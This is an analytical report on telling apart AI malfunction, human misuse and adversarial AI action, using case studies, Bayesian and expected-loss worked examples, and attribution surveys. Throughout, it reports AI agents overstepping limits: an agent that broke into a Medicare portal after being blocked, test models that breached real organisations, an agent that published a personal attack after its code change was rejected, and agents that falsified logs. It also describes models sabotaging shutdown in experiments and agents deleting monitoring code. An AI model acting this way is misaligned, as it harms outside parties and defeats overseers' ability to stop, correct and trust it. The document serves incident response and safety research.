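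Tool logs and written reasoning are best read together. A model's report of its own work can be wrong. Claude told the GTG-1002 operators that it had obtained passwords that turned out not to work. Command logs are more reliable, though agents at OpenAI had learned to falsify some of theirs. If a command, the machine's response and the model's reasoning all agree, and an outside machine recorded the same event, somebody would have had to tamper with several records to create a false account.

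### The matplotlib case, with only a public trail

In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting tool for the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent then published a 1,100-word post attacking him by name, as Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He could see the agent's posts and its public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but not its prompts, its reasoning or who paid for its models.

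Activity records showed the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and it wrote the post eight hours into this period. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was running by itself at the time, but he pointed out that somebody could have started the session with orders to retaliate against anyone who got in the way. His analysis of the times of day was less successful because the agent spent much of its time answering other people, so the pattern probably reflected when Americans were online.

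The agent's operator then came forward anonymously, described the project as a social experiment, and denied having ordered the post or read it before it appeared. The operator's typical instructions had been "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A file that defined the agent's personality told it "Don’t stand down" and called it a "scientific programming God".

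Shambaugh put the probability at 75% that the agent had acted without direction, 20% that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person had posed as an AI. He reasoned in part that a person was unlikely to have done the research and writing by hand so quickly and with such obvious factual errors. The operator's own writing also had spelling mistakes and a different voice, and the operator's post used curly apostrophes where the agent used straight ones.

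The operator's account, including the personality file, may be invented. A cryptocurrency named after the agent appeared within an hour or two of the story spreading widely, which could have given somebody a financial motive, though Shambaugh thinks strangers probably created it. The agent's prompt would certainly have been better evidence than everything Shambaugh had. A reader of Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt, but that is too strict, since people often have to judge probabilities without the best evidence.

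The 75% covers both an agent whose operator gave it a combative personality and then neglected it, and an agent that gradually rewrote its own personality file, so it is also not a probability of adversarial action by an AI system. Classifying either case as adversarial action requires knowing whether the agent understood that it was harming Shambaugh. Without access to the agent's reasoning, nobody can say how much of the 75% is adversarial action rather than malfunction through poor supervision.

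Shambaugh thinks the distinction matters less than people suppose, because harassment now takes little effort, whoever directs it. He may be right from a victim's point of view, but a responder needs to make the distinction to know whether finding the operator will stop the harassment. In this case it apparently did. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

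### Replaying the model under changed instructions

In a replay, investigators run the same model through the same situation many times and change one thing, often the instructions. If a clearer instruction stops the behaviour, the model had probably misunderstood what people wanted. If the behaviour continues after every clarification, the model more likely has an aim that conflicts with theirs.

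The best-known example comes from Palisade Research, which reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a set of maths problems. Many readers took this as a sign that AI systems want to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) rebuilt the experiment at Google DeepMind for *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* and ran several versions of it 1,000 times each with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

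| What the model was told | How often it complied with the shutdown |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, with the shutdown coming only after the task | 100% |

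The 7% overstates the sabotage because the researchers counted anything short of immediate compliance as a refusal, including saving work or opening a file. The model's reasoning suggested that it often mistook the shutdown notice for part of the puzzle. When models had received a plain warning, 89% of their refusals included similar reasoning.

The clearest instructions also removed the resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the experiment was better evidence of accidents caused by ambiguous instructions than of models with their own agenda. They didn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

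Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time even when explicitly told not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Palisade's wordings for clarifying the instructions worked less well than their own. An investigator who tested only one clarification could therefore have cleared or blamed the same model, depending on the phrasing.

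A critic in the discussion under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post objected that a model may reason that avoiding shutdown helps it finish its task, and obey only because it gives priority to an explicit instruction. Clarifying the instruction would then suppress the behaviour without removing the reasoning behind it. The researchers replied that the goal of finishing the assigned task is enough to explain the results, and is far less worrying than a lasting drive to survive because people can override it with an explicit instruction.

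The dispute matters less to responders than to researchers. Both sides can accept that the model was trying to complete its task. A model that disables a shutdown mechanism for that reason still obstructs the people trying to stop it, at least until somebody finds an instruction that prevents this.

Later work has made such tests more like a procedure. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, provides six test settings in which models behave worryingly and a two-step protocol that starts by generating hypotheses about the cause. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson imagine a coding agent caught putting a bug into the software that monitors it. They want methods that can clear a model as well as incriminate it, since a model that is merely confused can also introduce such a bug.

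*If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests a way to tell whether an agent that deleted monitoring code was confused or meant to escape monitoring. A simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough to stop a confused agent, but one that meant to escape would find a way round it. Responders could add such a filter to an isolated copy of the agent and watch what it does, although a capable agent might recognise the test and behave.

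To replay an incident, investigators need the same model with the same tools, documents and stored memory. An agent like MJ Rathbun, which used several models and could edit its own personality file, would be very hard to reconstruct. Even a perfect reconstruction shows only how copies of the model tend to behave, which is indirect evidence of why one of them acted as it did during the incident.

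Investigators should also ask whether the model could do the task correctly. In their study of scheming in posted conversations, Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed their classifier to assume ordinary error when in doubt, but they expect that assumption to become less plausible for some kinds of behaviour as models improve. If replays show a model following an instruction correctly 999 times in 1,000, misunderstanding is a weak explanation for the one failure.

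### False flags in both directions

NotPetya's ransom note made one kind of human attacker look like another. In IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*, Joe Saunders, who runs a security company, says that convincing false flags used to take considerable expertise and that AI makes them easier to create. He sells defences against attackers, so he has a reason to stress the danger, but he is probably right that AI makes it easier to imitate a writing style.

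People can also pose as AI agents. Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, contained a large amount of activity by people pretending to be AI, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*. Shambaugh cites an early estimate by Tsinghua University researchers that people accounted for 54% of the activity there.

Attackers can disguise their activity as an AI assistant's. In 2026 a suspected North Korean group named the access keys it created after Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, so that they would blend in. Help Net Security also reports that the group changed settings inside victims' code so that malware was downloaded when victims started their own AI coding assistant. An engineer who found these traces might blame the assistant and mistake misuse for a malfunction.

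By contrast, AISI's agent passed itself off as several people. Google investigated an influence-campaign platform that prompted models to add "intentional typos to avoid sounding like an automated tool". Spelling mistakes were one of the clues that helped Shambaugh tell the operator's writing from the agent's. They were reasonable evidence in February 2026, but they will be weaker evidence as more people write such prompts.

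Genuine traces may still raise doubts if they were very easy to find. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, where they were likely to be detected, when they could have used their own. She suggested that they wanted Washington to see what they could do, but they may just have wanted the best available tool. The attack counts as misuse under either motive.

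Responders can allow for false flags by asking how hard each clue would be to fake. The language of a comment, the name of an account and the style of a message are very easy to fake. Matching records at two organisations that haven't shared their findings are much harder to plant. Hugging Face and OpenAI, for example, independently found the same outside account.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

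Intelligence agencies have a method for weighing such clues, called analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, developed it to stop analysts from collecting support for whichever explanation occurred to them first. Analysts list all the plausible explanations and all the evidence, and mark in a grid how well each item fits each explanation. Items that fit every explanation don't help them choose. They then favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

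A grid for the matplotlib case might look like this.

| Evidence | The agent acted without direction | The operator directed it | A person posed as an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **59 hours of continuous activity** | Fits | Fits | Hard to explain |
| **Long posts written very quickly** | Fits | Fits | Fits only if the person used a chatbot |
| **Operator denies ordering the post** | Fits | Fits, since a guilty operator would also deny it | Fits |
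| **The agent apologised and attacked nobody else** | Fits | Counts against an operator who wanted a stir | Counts against a hoaxer |
| **Operator stayed silent for six days** | Fits less well | Fits | Fits |

Most of the evidence counts against a person posing as an AI, but very little of it distinguishes an undirected agent from a directed one. The two pieces of evidence that do are weak and support opposite conclusions. Shambaugh's odds of 75% to 20% may be right, but they depend heavily on how far he trusts the operator and how likely he thought such behaviour was beforehand.

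Tests of the method have been disappointing. In 2018 David Mandel and colleagues published an experiment in which 50 British intelligence analysts worked on a probability problem, half of them using the method, which they had just learned. That half were slightly less accurate than those who used no particular method, although they were better at judging which information was useful. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

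That experiment used a well-defined problem with a known answer, and it didn't test whether the method stops people from forgetting an explanation altogether. At present, a grid may be most useful for reminding responders that an AI system might have its own aim. They would probably get better probabilities by having several people write down estimates separately and averaging them than by using a grid.

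### The Grunow-Finke score

Health officials face a similar problem with disease outbreaks, which may be natural or deliberate. In 2002 Roland Grunow and Ernst-Jürgen Finke published a scoring system for distinguishing the two. Investigators look for features such as a political or terrorist motive, an unusual strain, an odd season or place, unusually rapid spread, and illness limited to one group of people. They give each feature zero to three points, multiply by a weight for its importance, and add up the results. A high total suggests a deliberate release. Grunow and Finke applied the system to an outbreak of tularaemia, a rodent-borne disease, in postwar Kosovo and judged it most likely natural.

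Researchers later tested the score on historical outbreaks with known causes. It rarely classified a natural outbreak as deliberate, but it missed many deliberate ones. A group including the epidemiologist Raina MacIntyre adjusted it to catch more. In 2024 the group reported that the virus behind Covid-19 scored 41 out of 60, which suggested an unnatural origin. The virus's origin remains in dispute, and critics can challenge individual scores because someone has to judge how many points a suspicious circumstance deserves.

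A score of this kind makes responders look for the same features in each AI incident and lets outsiders see which judgement produced the result. But nobody could calibrate one yet, because there are only a handful of confirmed cases of adversarial action by an AI system. A two-way score would also leave out the third cause. Responders might need one score for human direction and another for whether the system knew what it was doing, and an incident could score high on both.

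### A worked example

An operator can assign probabilities to all three causes at once. Suppose the payment network's operator starts with a 50% chance of malfunction, 35% of misuse and 15% of adversarial action, based on what usually causes unexplained changes by a capable agent. These figures are invented, and they give malfunction a much smaller share than it has in In-Q-Tel's old collection of incidents.

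Specialists then discover that somebody or something has altered the logs from that night. The operator estimates that this would happen in 5% of malfunctions, perhaps through a faulty clean-up program, and in 60% of cases of either misuse or adversarial action. For each cause, the operator multiplies the starting probability by the chance of seeing the clue:

- malfunction: 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025
- misuse: 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.210
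- adversarial action: 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.090

These add up to 0.325, and dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities. The developer then searches the agent's prompts and finds no instructions from outside. The operator expects this result in 90% of malfunctions and 90% of adversarial actions, but in only 5% of misuse cases, because misuse normally leaves instructions behind.

| | Malfunction | Misuse | Adversarial action |
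|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| **After finding altered logs** | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| **After finding no outside instructions** | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.71 |

The leading explanation changes twice, and adversarial action, which started as the least likely cause, ends far ahead. Neither clue could have produced this result alone, because the altered logs do not distinguish misuse from adversarial action, and the missing instructions do not distinguish malfunction from adversarial action. If the developer's search had come first, the operator would have put malfunction at 75% and might have reopened the network before anybody examined the logs.

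The probability of malfunction also rises at the last step, from 0.08 to 0.20, although no new evidence points towards it. It rises because misuse has become less likely, which increases the probabilities of malfunction and adversarial action in the same proportion.

The result depends on how thorough the search was. A developer who checked only what the operator's staff had typed would miss instructions that an outsider had planted in documents the agent read. Such a search might find nothing in half of all misuse cases. Raising that probability from 0.05 to 0.5 gives final probabilities of 0.11 for malfunction, 0.50 for misuse and 0.39 for adversarial action, so misuse is again the most likely cause.

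The calculation also assumes that the two clues are independent once the cause is known. If whoever altered the logs could also have deleted the instructions, failing to find instructions is much weaker evidence, and the operator would have to ask the developer for copies stored where neither the agent nor an intruder could reach them.

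## What a wrong guess costs, and when to act before the cause is known

To choose a response, the payment network's operator needs to estimate how much harm each mistake would do, as well as how likely each cause is. After finding the altered logs, the operator thought misuse was the most likely cause, at about 65%. Hunting for a human attacker could still be a bad choice if it would be disastrous in the remaining 35% of cases.

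### The six errors

| Believed cause | True cause | What responders do | Main losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malfunction** | Misuse | Repair and reopen | The attacker carries on, and repairs may destroy the evidence |
| **Malfunction** | Adversarial action | Repair and reopen | The agent carries on and may spread |
| **Misuse** | Malfunction | Stay closed and look for a culprit | Lost service, and perhaps an innocent party accused |
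| **Misuse** | Adversarial action | Look for a person or blame a state | The agent carries on, and a conflict may begin |
| **Adversarial action** | Malfunction | Withdraw the model everywhere | Lost service for every customer |
| **Adversarial action** | Misuse | Withdraw the model everywhere | Lost service, while the attacker moves to another model |

Lost service is the easiest loss to estimate, because a company knows roughly what it earns in an hour. The loss mostly stops growing when service resumes. Continued harm is harder to estimate because responders don't know how far the attacker or agent has got.

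Losing evidence makes later decisions worse, although the harm is hard to measure. It can also hide the original mistake. An operator who mistakes an attack for a malfunction and wipes the affected servers may never discover the error, and will probably respond the same way next time.

False alarms can do harm even if nobody retaliates. Ryan Shandler, a political scientist who studies reactions to cyberattacks, says in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) that even a minor attack can frighten people into giving up civil liberties for security. He mentions a reported cyberattack on a Florida water plant that turned out to be an employee's mistake. Until the story was corrected, the public would have had as much reason to be afraid as if the attack had been real.

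The largest possible loss, a conflict begun by mistake, is also the hardest to quantify. Neither NotPetya nor the other misread incidents led to such a conflict.

### The rule for two causes

The expected loss of a response is the average of its possible losses, weighted by probability. A response with a 10% chance of losing $50 million and a 90% chance of losing nothing has an expected loss of $5 million. The usual advice is to choose the response with the smallest expected loss.

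Suppose first that there are only two possibilities, error and hostile action, and let *p* be the probability of hostile action. Responders who treat an error as hostile suffer an extra loss, *C*(false alarm), compared with what they would have lost by treating it correctly. Responders who treat hostile action as an error suffer an extra loss, *C*(miss). They should act as if the incident is hostile when

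*p* × *C*(miss) > (1 − *p*) × *C*(false alarm),

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*(false alarm) / (*C*(false alarm) + *C*(miss)).

Suppose that keeping the agent locked out needlessly costs the payment network an extra $3 million, and that reopening with a hostile agent inside costs an extra $45 million. The lockout then has the lower expected cost if the probability of hostile action is above 3 / 48, or about 6%. The operator should keep the agent locked out unless error is more than 15 times as likely as hostile action.

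Baliga and colleagues' rule for retaliation is a special case in which the loss is 1 − *y* for a false alarm and *y* for a miss. Because the losses differ, their defender may have to be nearly certain before retaliating, while the payment network can act on a modest suspicion.

### Three causes and four responses

With three possible causes, the operator has to compare whole rows of losses rather than rely on a single threshold. These example losses are invented and are in millions of dollars.

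| Response | Malfunction | Misuse | Adversarial action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repair and resume** | 1 | 20 | 60 |
| **Pursue a human attacker** | 15 | 2 | 50 |
| **Shut down the model everywhere** | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| **Contain locally and accuse nobody** | 4 | 7 | 15 |

Repairing and resuming loses almost nothing after a malfunction but loses 60 if a hostile agent is still at large. Pursuing a human attacker is almost as bad in that case, because the agent spreads while responders look for a person. Only the developer could shut the model down everywhere, and doing so would take it away from customers who had no trouble with it. Local containment is never the best response to a known cause, but it avoids a terrible outcome whatever the cause turns out to be.

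At the operator's starting probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, the expected loss from repairing and resuming is

0.50 × 1 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.15 × 60 = 16.5.

The same sum for each response, at each stage of the investigation, gives the following figures. They use the unrounded probabilities.

| Response | At the start | After finding altered logs | After finding no outside instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
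| **Repair and resume** | 16.5 | 29.6 | 44.7 |
| **Pursue a human attacker** | 15.7 | 16.3 | 38.7 |
| **Shut down the model everywhere** | 9.95 | **8.2** | **5.4** |
| **Contain locally and accuse nobody** | **6.7** | 9.0 | 12.1 |

Malfunction is the most likely cause at the start, but the response that suits it is the worst of the four. Local containment is clearly the best.

Once the operator has found the altered logs, misuse is the most likely cause, at about 65%, but pursuing a human attacker loses about twice as much on average as shutting the model down. Most of the loss from pursuing an attacker comes from the 28% chance of adversarial action. Shutting down also loses slightly less on average than containment, although it is not the ideal response to misuse.

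Pursuing a culprit would require much stronger evidence. The operator would have to be more than 69% sure of misuse before pursuit was better than local containment if malfunction were the only other possibility, and more than 87% sure if adversarial action were. This supports identifying the cause before pursuing a culprit, but not before containing the incident.

The order of the evidence also matters less than it seemed to. If the developer's search had come first, reopening would have had an expected loss of 14.8, against 6.6 for containment, even with a 75% probability of malfunction. If a careless search had left misuse as the most likely cause, at 50%, shutdown would still have been the better choice, with an expected loss of 7.5 against 9.8. The operator and the developer can therefore agree about what to do even if they disagree about the cause.

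### How long it is worth waiting

If the operator knew the cause at the start, the loss would be 1 after a malfunction, 2 after misuse and 3 after adversarial action. Weighting these losses by the starting probabilities gives an expected loss of 1.65. Containment has an expected loss of 6.7, so knowing the cause with certainty would reduce the expected loss by 5.05. Finding out the cause is not worthwhile if the money and delay involved would add more than that to the loss.

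Real evidence is worth much less. If the operator can check the logs before choosing, there is a 32.5% chance that they turn out to be altered. The operator then switches to shutdown, with an expected loss of 8.2. Otherwise the operator stays with containment, with an expected loss of 5.6. The average is 6.45, so checking lowers the expected loss by only 0.25, even though it can reverse the operator's beliefs about the cause. Evidence is valuable only when it changes the response, and here the new response is barely better than the one it replaces.

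Searching the prompts is worth about 0.6. Doing both is worth about 1.4, more than the two separate values combined, because it can reveal altered logs along with planted instructions. That combination would make misuse about 95% likely, enough to justify pursuing a person.

Whether to wait then depends on how much the delay adds to the loss. If each hour adds 0.5, whatever the cause of the incident, the operator should wait at most about ten hours to be certain of the cause, less than three hours for the results of both checks, and half an hour for the logs alone.

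Delay usually does more harm when the agent is hostile and still connected. If harm then grows by 10 units an hour, and there is a 15% chance that the agent is hostile and connected, each hour of delay adds 1.5 units of harm on average. Waiting even an hour to finish both checks would not be justified, so the operator should contain the agent first and look at the logs afterwards.

In this example, leaving the agent connected during the investigation has much the same effect as repairing it and resuming, because the agent keeps running in both cases. People often describe doing nothing until the facts are known as neutral, but here it means acting as if the incident were a malfunction, without anyone having to justify that assumption.

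The calculation slightly overstates the loss from containment because it treats each choice as final. An operator who contains the agent at noon can still ask the developer for a shutdown at three, and would then lose less than 15 if the agent proved hostile. A public accusation is harder to take back. When two responses come out close, as shutdown and containment do after the altered logs, the one that leaves more options open is probably better than the calculation shows.

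### When nobody knows the losses

The numbers in the example are invented, and in a real incident most of them would be guesses, but responders can still check which guesses affect the decision. The initial choice of containment is fairly safe. It is better than shutdown unless the loss from containing a hostile agent locally exceeds about 37, more than double the assumed 15. It is also better than reopening, even if a hostile agent would do no damage, because of the risk of misuse.

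The decision to shut down the model after finding the altered logs depends on a precise loss estimate. If the loss from a shutdown in a case of misuse is 11.2 instead of 10, containment becomes the better choice. Nobody could estimate that loss within 12% during the incident, so it would be unreasonable to defend the shutdown by citing this calculation.

The choice also depends on whose losses the table counts. Much of the damage from a mistaken reopening would fall on customers and other companies. Suppose the operator's own loss from reopening is only 5 if the cause is misuse or adversarial action, and its own loss from containment is 4 whatever the cause. Reopening then has an expected loss of 3.0, which looks better than the 4 for containment. An operator could do this calculation honestly and still choose an action that endangers everyone else.

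When the probabilities are unknown, developers can pick the response whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table that is shutdown, whose worst loss is 12, compared with 15 for containment. But because this rule ignores probability, developers who followed it would withdraw a model from all their customers after every unexplained fault, even one that was 99% likely to be a misread request.

The formula is harder to use when losses have no upper limit. Some people think an AI system out of human control could do permanent damage to humanity. As *C*(miss) grows, the threshold falls towards zero, and eventually no evidence could make responders confident enough to reopen anything. But a mistaken accusation could start a nuclear war, and by the same argument that raises the threshold. If both errors can be infinitely bad, the formula gives no answer.

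It is more useful to ask how large a loss would justify acting than to treat the loss as infinite, because responders can more easily debate a finite figure. If the chance of hostile action is only 1 in 1,000 and a false alarm costs $3 million, locking the agent out is worthwhile once missing an attack would add about $3 billion in losses. NotPetya probably caused billions of dollars in damage, so a loss of that size is conceivable for an agent that could spread through many companies, but absurd for one confined to a single office.

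### When to name a culprit

The decision whether to accuse somebody in public has its own version of the rule. In *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) model this decision as a "blame game" between an attacker and a victim. The attacker is vulnerable if blame would hurt it, for example because it is open to a counterattack or would be embarrassed by exposure. The victim may or may not know whether the attacker is vulnerable.

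A victim who doesn't know has a belief, *v*, about the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. If it blames a vulnerable attacker, it gains *g*. If it blames one that can't be hurt, it pays *C*, perhaps because it has issued an ultimatum it can't enforce or because the attacker hits back. If it stays silent, it pays *n*, for instance in public anger. Blaming is better when

*vg* − (1 − *v*)*C* > −*n*, or *v* > (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*).

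This is the two-cause rule again, with *C* − *n* as the false alarm and *g* + *n* as the miss. (The paper's conclusion prints a different expression, which doesn't follow from these payoffs.)

Public anger lowers the threshold for blaming someone but adds no evidence. If *C* is 10, *g* is 4 and *n* is 2, the victim should be at least 57% sure before it blames anyone. If outcry raises *n* to 6, it needs to be only 29% sure. A government under pressure to name somebody may be acting rationally by its own standards and still be more likely to blame the wrong party.

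A victim is sometimes better off saying nothing, even when it knows who attacked it. Syria did not blame Israel for destroying its unfinished nuclear facility, and Japan did not openly accuse China of cutting off rare earth exports to put pressure on it. Edwards and colleagues argue that neither victim had a good way to punish the attacker, so an accusation would have made it look weak. They suggest that Iran's early silence about Stuxnet may be another example, but this is doubtful because the Iranians seem at first to have thought their machines were just breaking down.

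The model covers whether blame would hurt a suspect, which is a separate question from whether the suspect is guilty. The victim in the game also decides about blame only after a real attack, so it never has to work out whether an incident was an attack or a malfunction. Asking whether a suspect is vulnerable to blame is still useful for AI incidents. Naming a runaway agent as the culprit doesn't punish the agent, but it could reassure a rival government that nobody is about to attack it.

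Edwards and colleagues also show how an accident can break a peace. A victim that wrongly believes a rival attacked it will blame the rival if it is confident that blame will hurt the rival. The rival, now injured itself, hits back if it reasons the same way. In ordinary times the same confidence helps keep the peace, because an attacker holds off when it expects the victim to respond with a punishment that outweighs the gain. Countries that deter each other well could therefore be more exposed to a stray AI agent than countries that expect little harm from each other's threats.

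One way around this is to hold a party responsible for what it could have prevented. In 2008 Israel warned Hamas, which governed Gaza, that it would be held responsible for rockets fired by another group there, so Israel didn't have to prove who had launched each one. A government could make a similar threat about AI agents running in a rival's data centres, but the threat would work only if the rival could find and stop the agents.

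### What people do when the culprit is uncertain

Jardine, Porter and Shandler measured how sure people want to be before they support retaliation. For *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), they had 2,025 Americans choose between pairs of scenarios. For example, intelligence sources might be 70% certain that China had attacked the United States in one scenario, and 40% certain that Britain had in the other. The scenarios also varied the kind of retaliation and the chance that the conflict would escalate. Support fell as certainty fell, and Georgia Tech reports that the researchers put the threshold for supporting retaliation at about 60% certainty.

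Under the two-cause rule, a threshold of 60% means treating wrongful retaliation as one and a half times as bad as letting an attacker go unpunished. Respondents weren't asked to compare the two harms, and the ratio seems low if the retaliation is military.

People also leaned more towards retaliation when the government was 50% sure that China was responsible than when it was 50% sure that Britain was. One good reason for this is that hitting an ally by mistake may do more damage than hitting a rival. But some people could also be double-counting their suspicion of China, because intelligence officers should already have factored in that China is a likelier attacker when they arrived at 50%. The survey can't separate these two explanations. Republicans cared more than Democrats about whether the suspect was an ally or a rival.

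An earlier survey, Hedgecock and Sukin's *Responding to uncertainty* (2023), varied the type of attack, the damage, and how soon and how certainly the government identified the attacker. Support for retaliation was high regardless of the damage, and depended most on the certainty and timing of the identification. This counts against the hope that the public weighs losses, because a bigger attack should normally change how much risk of error people will accept.

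In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) found a more complicated pattern among 735 West Point cadets. They gave the cadets a story about an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among four American soldiers and eight civilians. They randomly varied whether the attack was armed or digital, and whether it came from the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. The cadets then chose a response, from doing nothing to using armed force against a state.

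After a cyberattack, 40.7% of cadets escalated, compared with 5.0% after an armed attack. Escalating meant moving from digital to armed force, or from targeting the insurgents to targeting the state behind them. Some of this gap comes from the design, because cadets responding to an armed attack had fewer ways to escalate. The researchers checked this by comparing the answers with random choice. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54% escalated, compared with 43% expected by chance. After an armed attack by the same group, 9% escalated, compared with 29% expected by chance. So the effect looks real but smaller than the first two percentages suggest.

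The escalation was mostly mild. Only 7% of cadets wanted an armed attack on Iran when its proxies were responsible, compared with 27% when its army was. Most cadets in the proxy scenario thought the ties to Iran were strong, but several explained that attacking Iran directly risked a larger war. One wrote that they could not prove the connection and would look "in the wrong".

When cadets read about insurgents with no named sponsor, about 58% thought a state was involved, most often Iran or China. The story gave them little reason to think so beyond the fact that the attackers had crossed a border. Yet only 8% chose to retaliate against the state they suspected, which is roughly in line with the loss table.

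Real victims may find this harder than cadets reading a story. In *Can you have it both ways?*, Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024) argue that anger makes people feel certain and want someone to blame, so the target of an unclaimed attack attributes it confidently on limited evidence while outsiders with the same facts hesitate. They tested this on 402 people using a fictional terrorist attack and found some support. This effect would be a good reason to have someone outside the victim organisation estimate the probabilities.

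*Denying the Obvious*, a study of covert actions that everyone can see through, found that even implausible denials influence how far the public wants to escalate. If a government accuses a rival of attacking through AI agents, the rival will probably say that the agents acted alone, a claim that has become plausible by 2026.

Responders also react to the penalties they face themselves. In a laboratory game reported in *Cyber Security*, some participants attacked a simulated network and others defended it. Defenders penalized for missed attacks acted more often, and the attackers then attacked less. Defenders penalized for false alarms acted less often, and attacks rose. A company that punishes engineers for needless shutdowns but seldom discovers the attacks they miss is probably leading them to wait for more evidence than it would want if it worked out the losses.

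## Who holds the evidence, who decides and what other governments are told

The loss calculation for the payment network assumes that the operator can get the logs, the prompts and the agent's reasoning when it needs them. In most incidents, several organisations hold that evidence, and some don't know that anything has happened. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that everyone involved sees only fragments of an AI-enabled cyberattack. It considers the lack of evidence about actual misuse more serious than any lack of information about what AI models can do.

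The developer usually knows first, and it often decides for itself when to tell anyone else.

### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent in an internal test was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read public and non-public files. The government later tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages about the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts them in order.

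OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. At 2.42 in the morning on 10 September, 29 days later, it e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency found the e-mail almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. By 15 September its staff had confirmed the weakness and rated the impact as low, and they took the portal offline that evening.

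Nothing suggests that Services Australia had noticed the intrusion before the e-mail, so it had apparently not yet formed a view of what kind of incident it was. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" otherwise.

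After OpenAI's e-mail, the agency treated the matter as a software vulnerability. On 19 September an adviser to the responsible minister asked the agency's head of information security whether he had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute, the government body best placed to ask why an agent had done this. He said he had not, because his staff had been concentrating on verifying and fixing the problem "from a cyber incident perspective". The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach the same day, nine days after the e-mail.

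Leaving the institute out made no difference to the portal, because closing it was right whatever the agent had been trying to do. The earlier delay was more dangerous, because anybody could have used the same weakness during the 12 weeks between the break-in and the e-mail. At the announcement of the government's response in November, the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between a vulnerability being detected and being exploited had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours (HeadTopics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*).

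OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more before it spoke to those affected. The argument for identifying the cause first is much weaker for warnings than for retaliation, because a company can correct an incomplete warning with a second e-mail. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes Kwon as saying the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

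The two sides also described the cause differently. Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the website had blocked the agent, which "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. That sounds like adversarial action by an AI system. Kwon called the incident accidental, which sounds like a malfunction, though he may only have meant that nobody at OpenAI intended it. The classification depends on whether the agent understood the blocks as a refusal or as a technical obstacle. OpenAI holds the best evidence on that question, which is the agent's own reasoning.

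OpenAI was no quicker to discuss another incident, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site. Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this did not fully address the complaint about executives. It also said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The industry did lack such a standard, but OpenAI had still informed more than 100 organisations of incidents by October.

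### Anthropic's and Google's tests

Anthropic acted much faster once it began its review. Prompted by OpenAI's 21 July disclosure about Hugging Face, it started reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July. It suspended all such tests the same day, when it saw signs that models might have had internet access. By 24 July it had found that three models had each broken into a real organisation, and it told the organisations on 27 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. It published its findings on 30 July. The review covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

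The earliest break-in dated from April, so about three months passed before anybody looked. Two of the three organisations had not noticed they were compromised, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. There seems to be no public record of how the third interpreted the intrusion.

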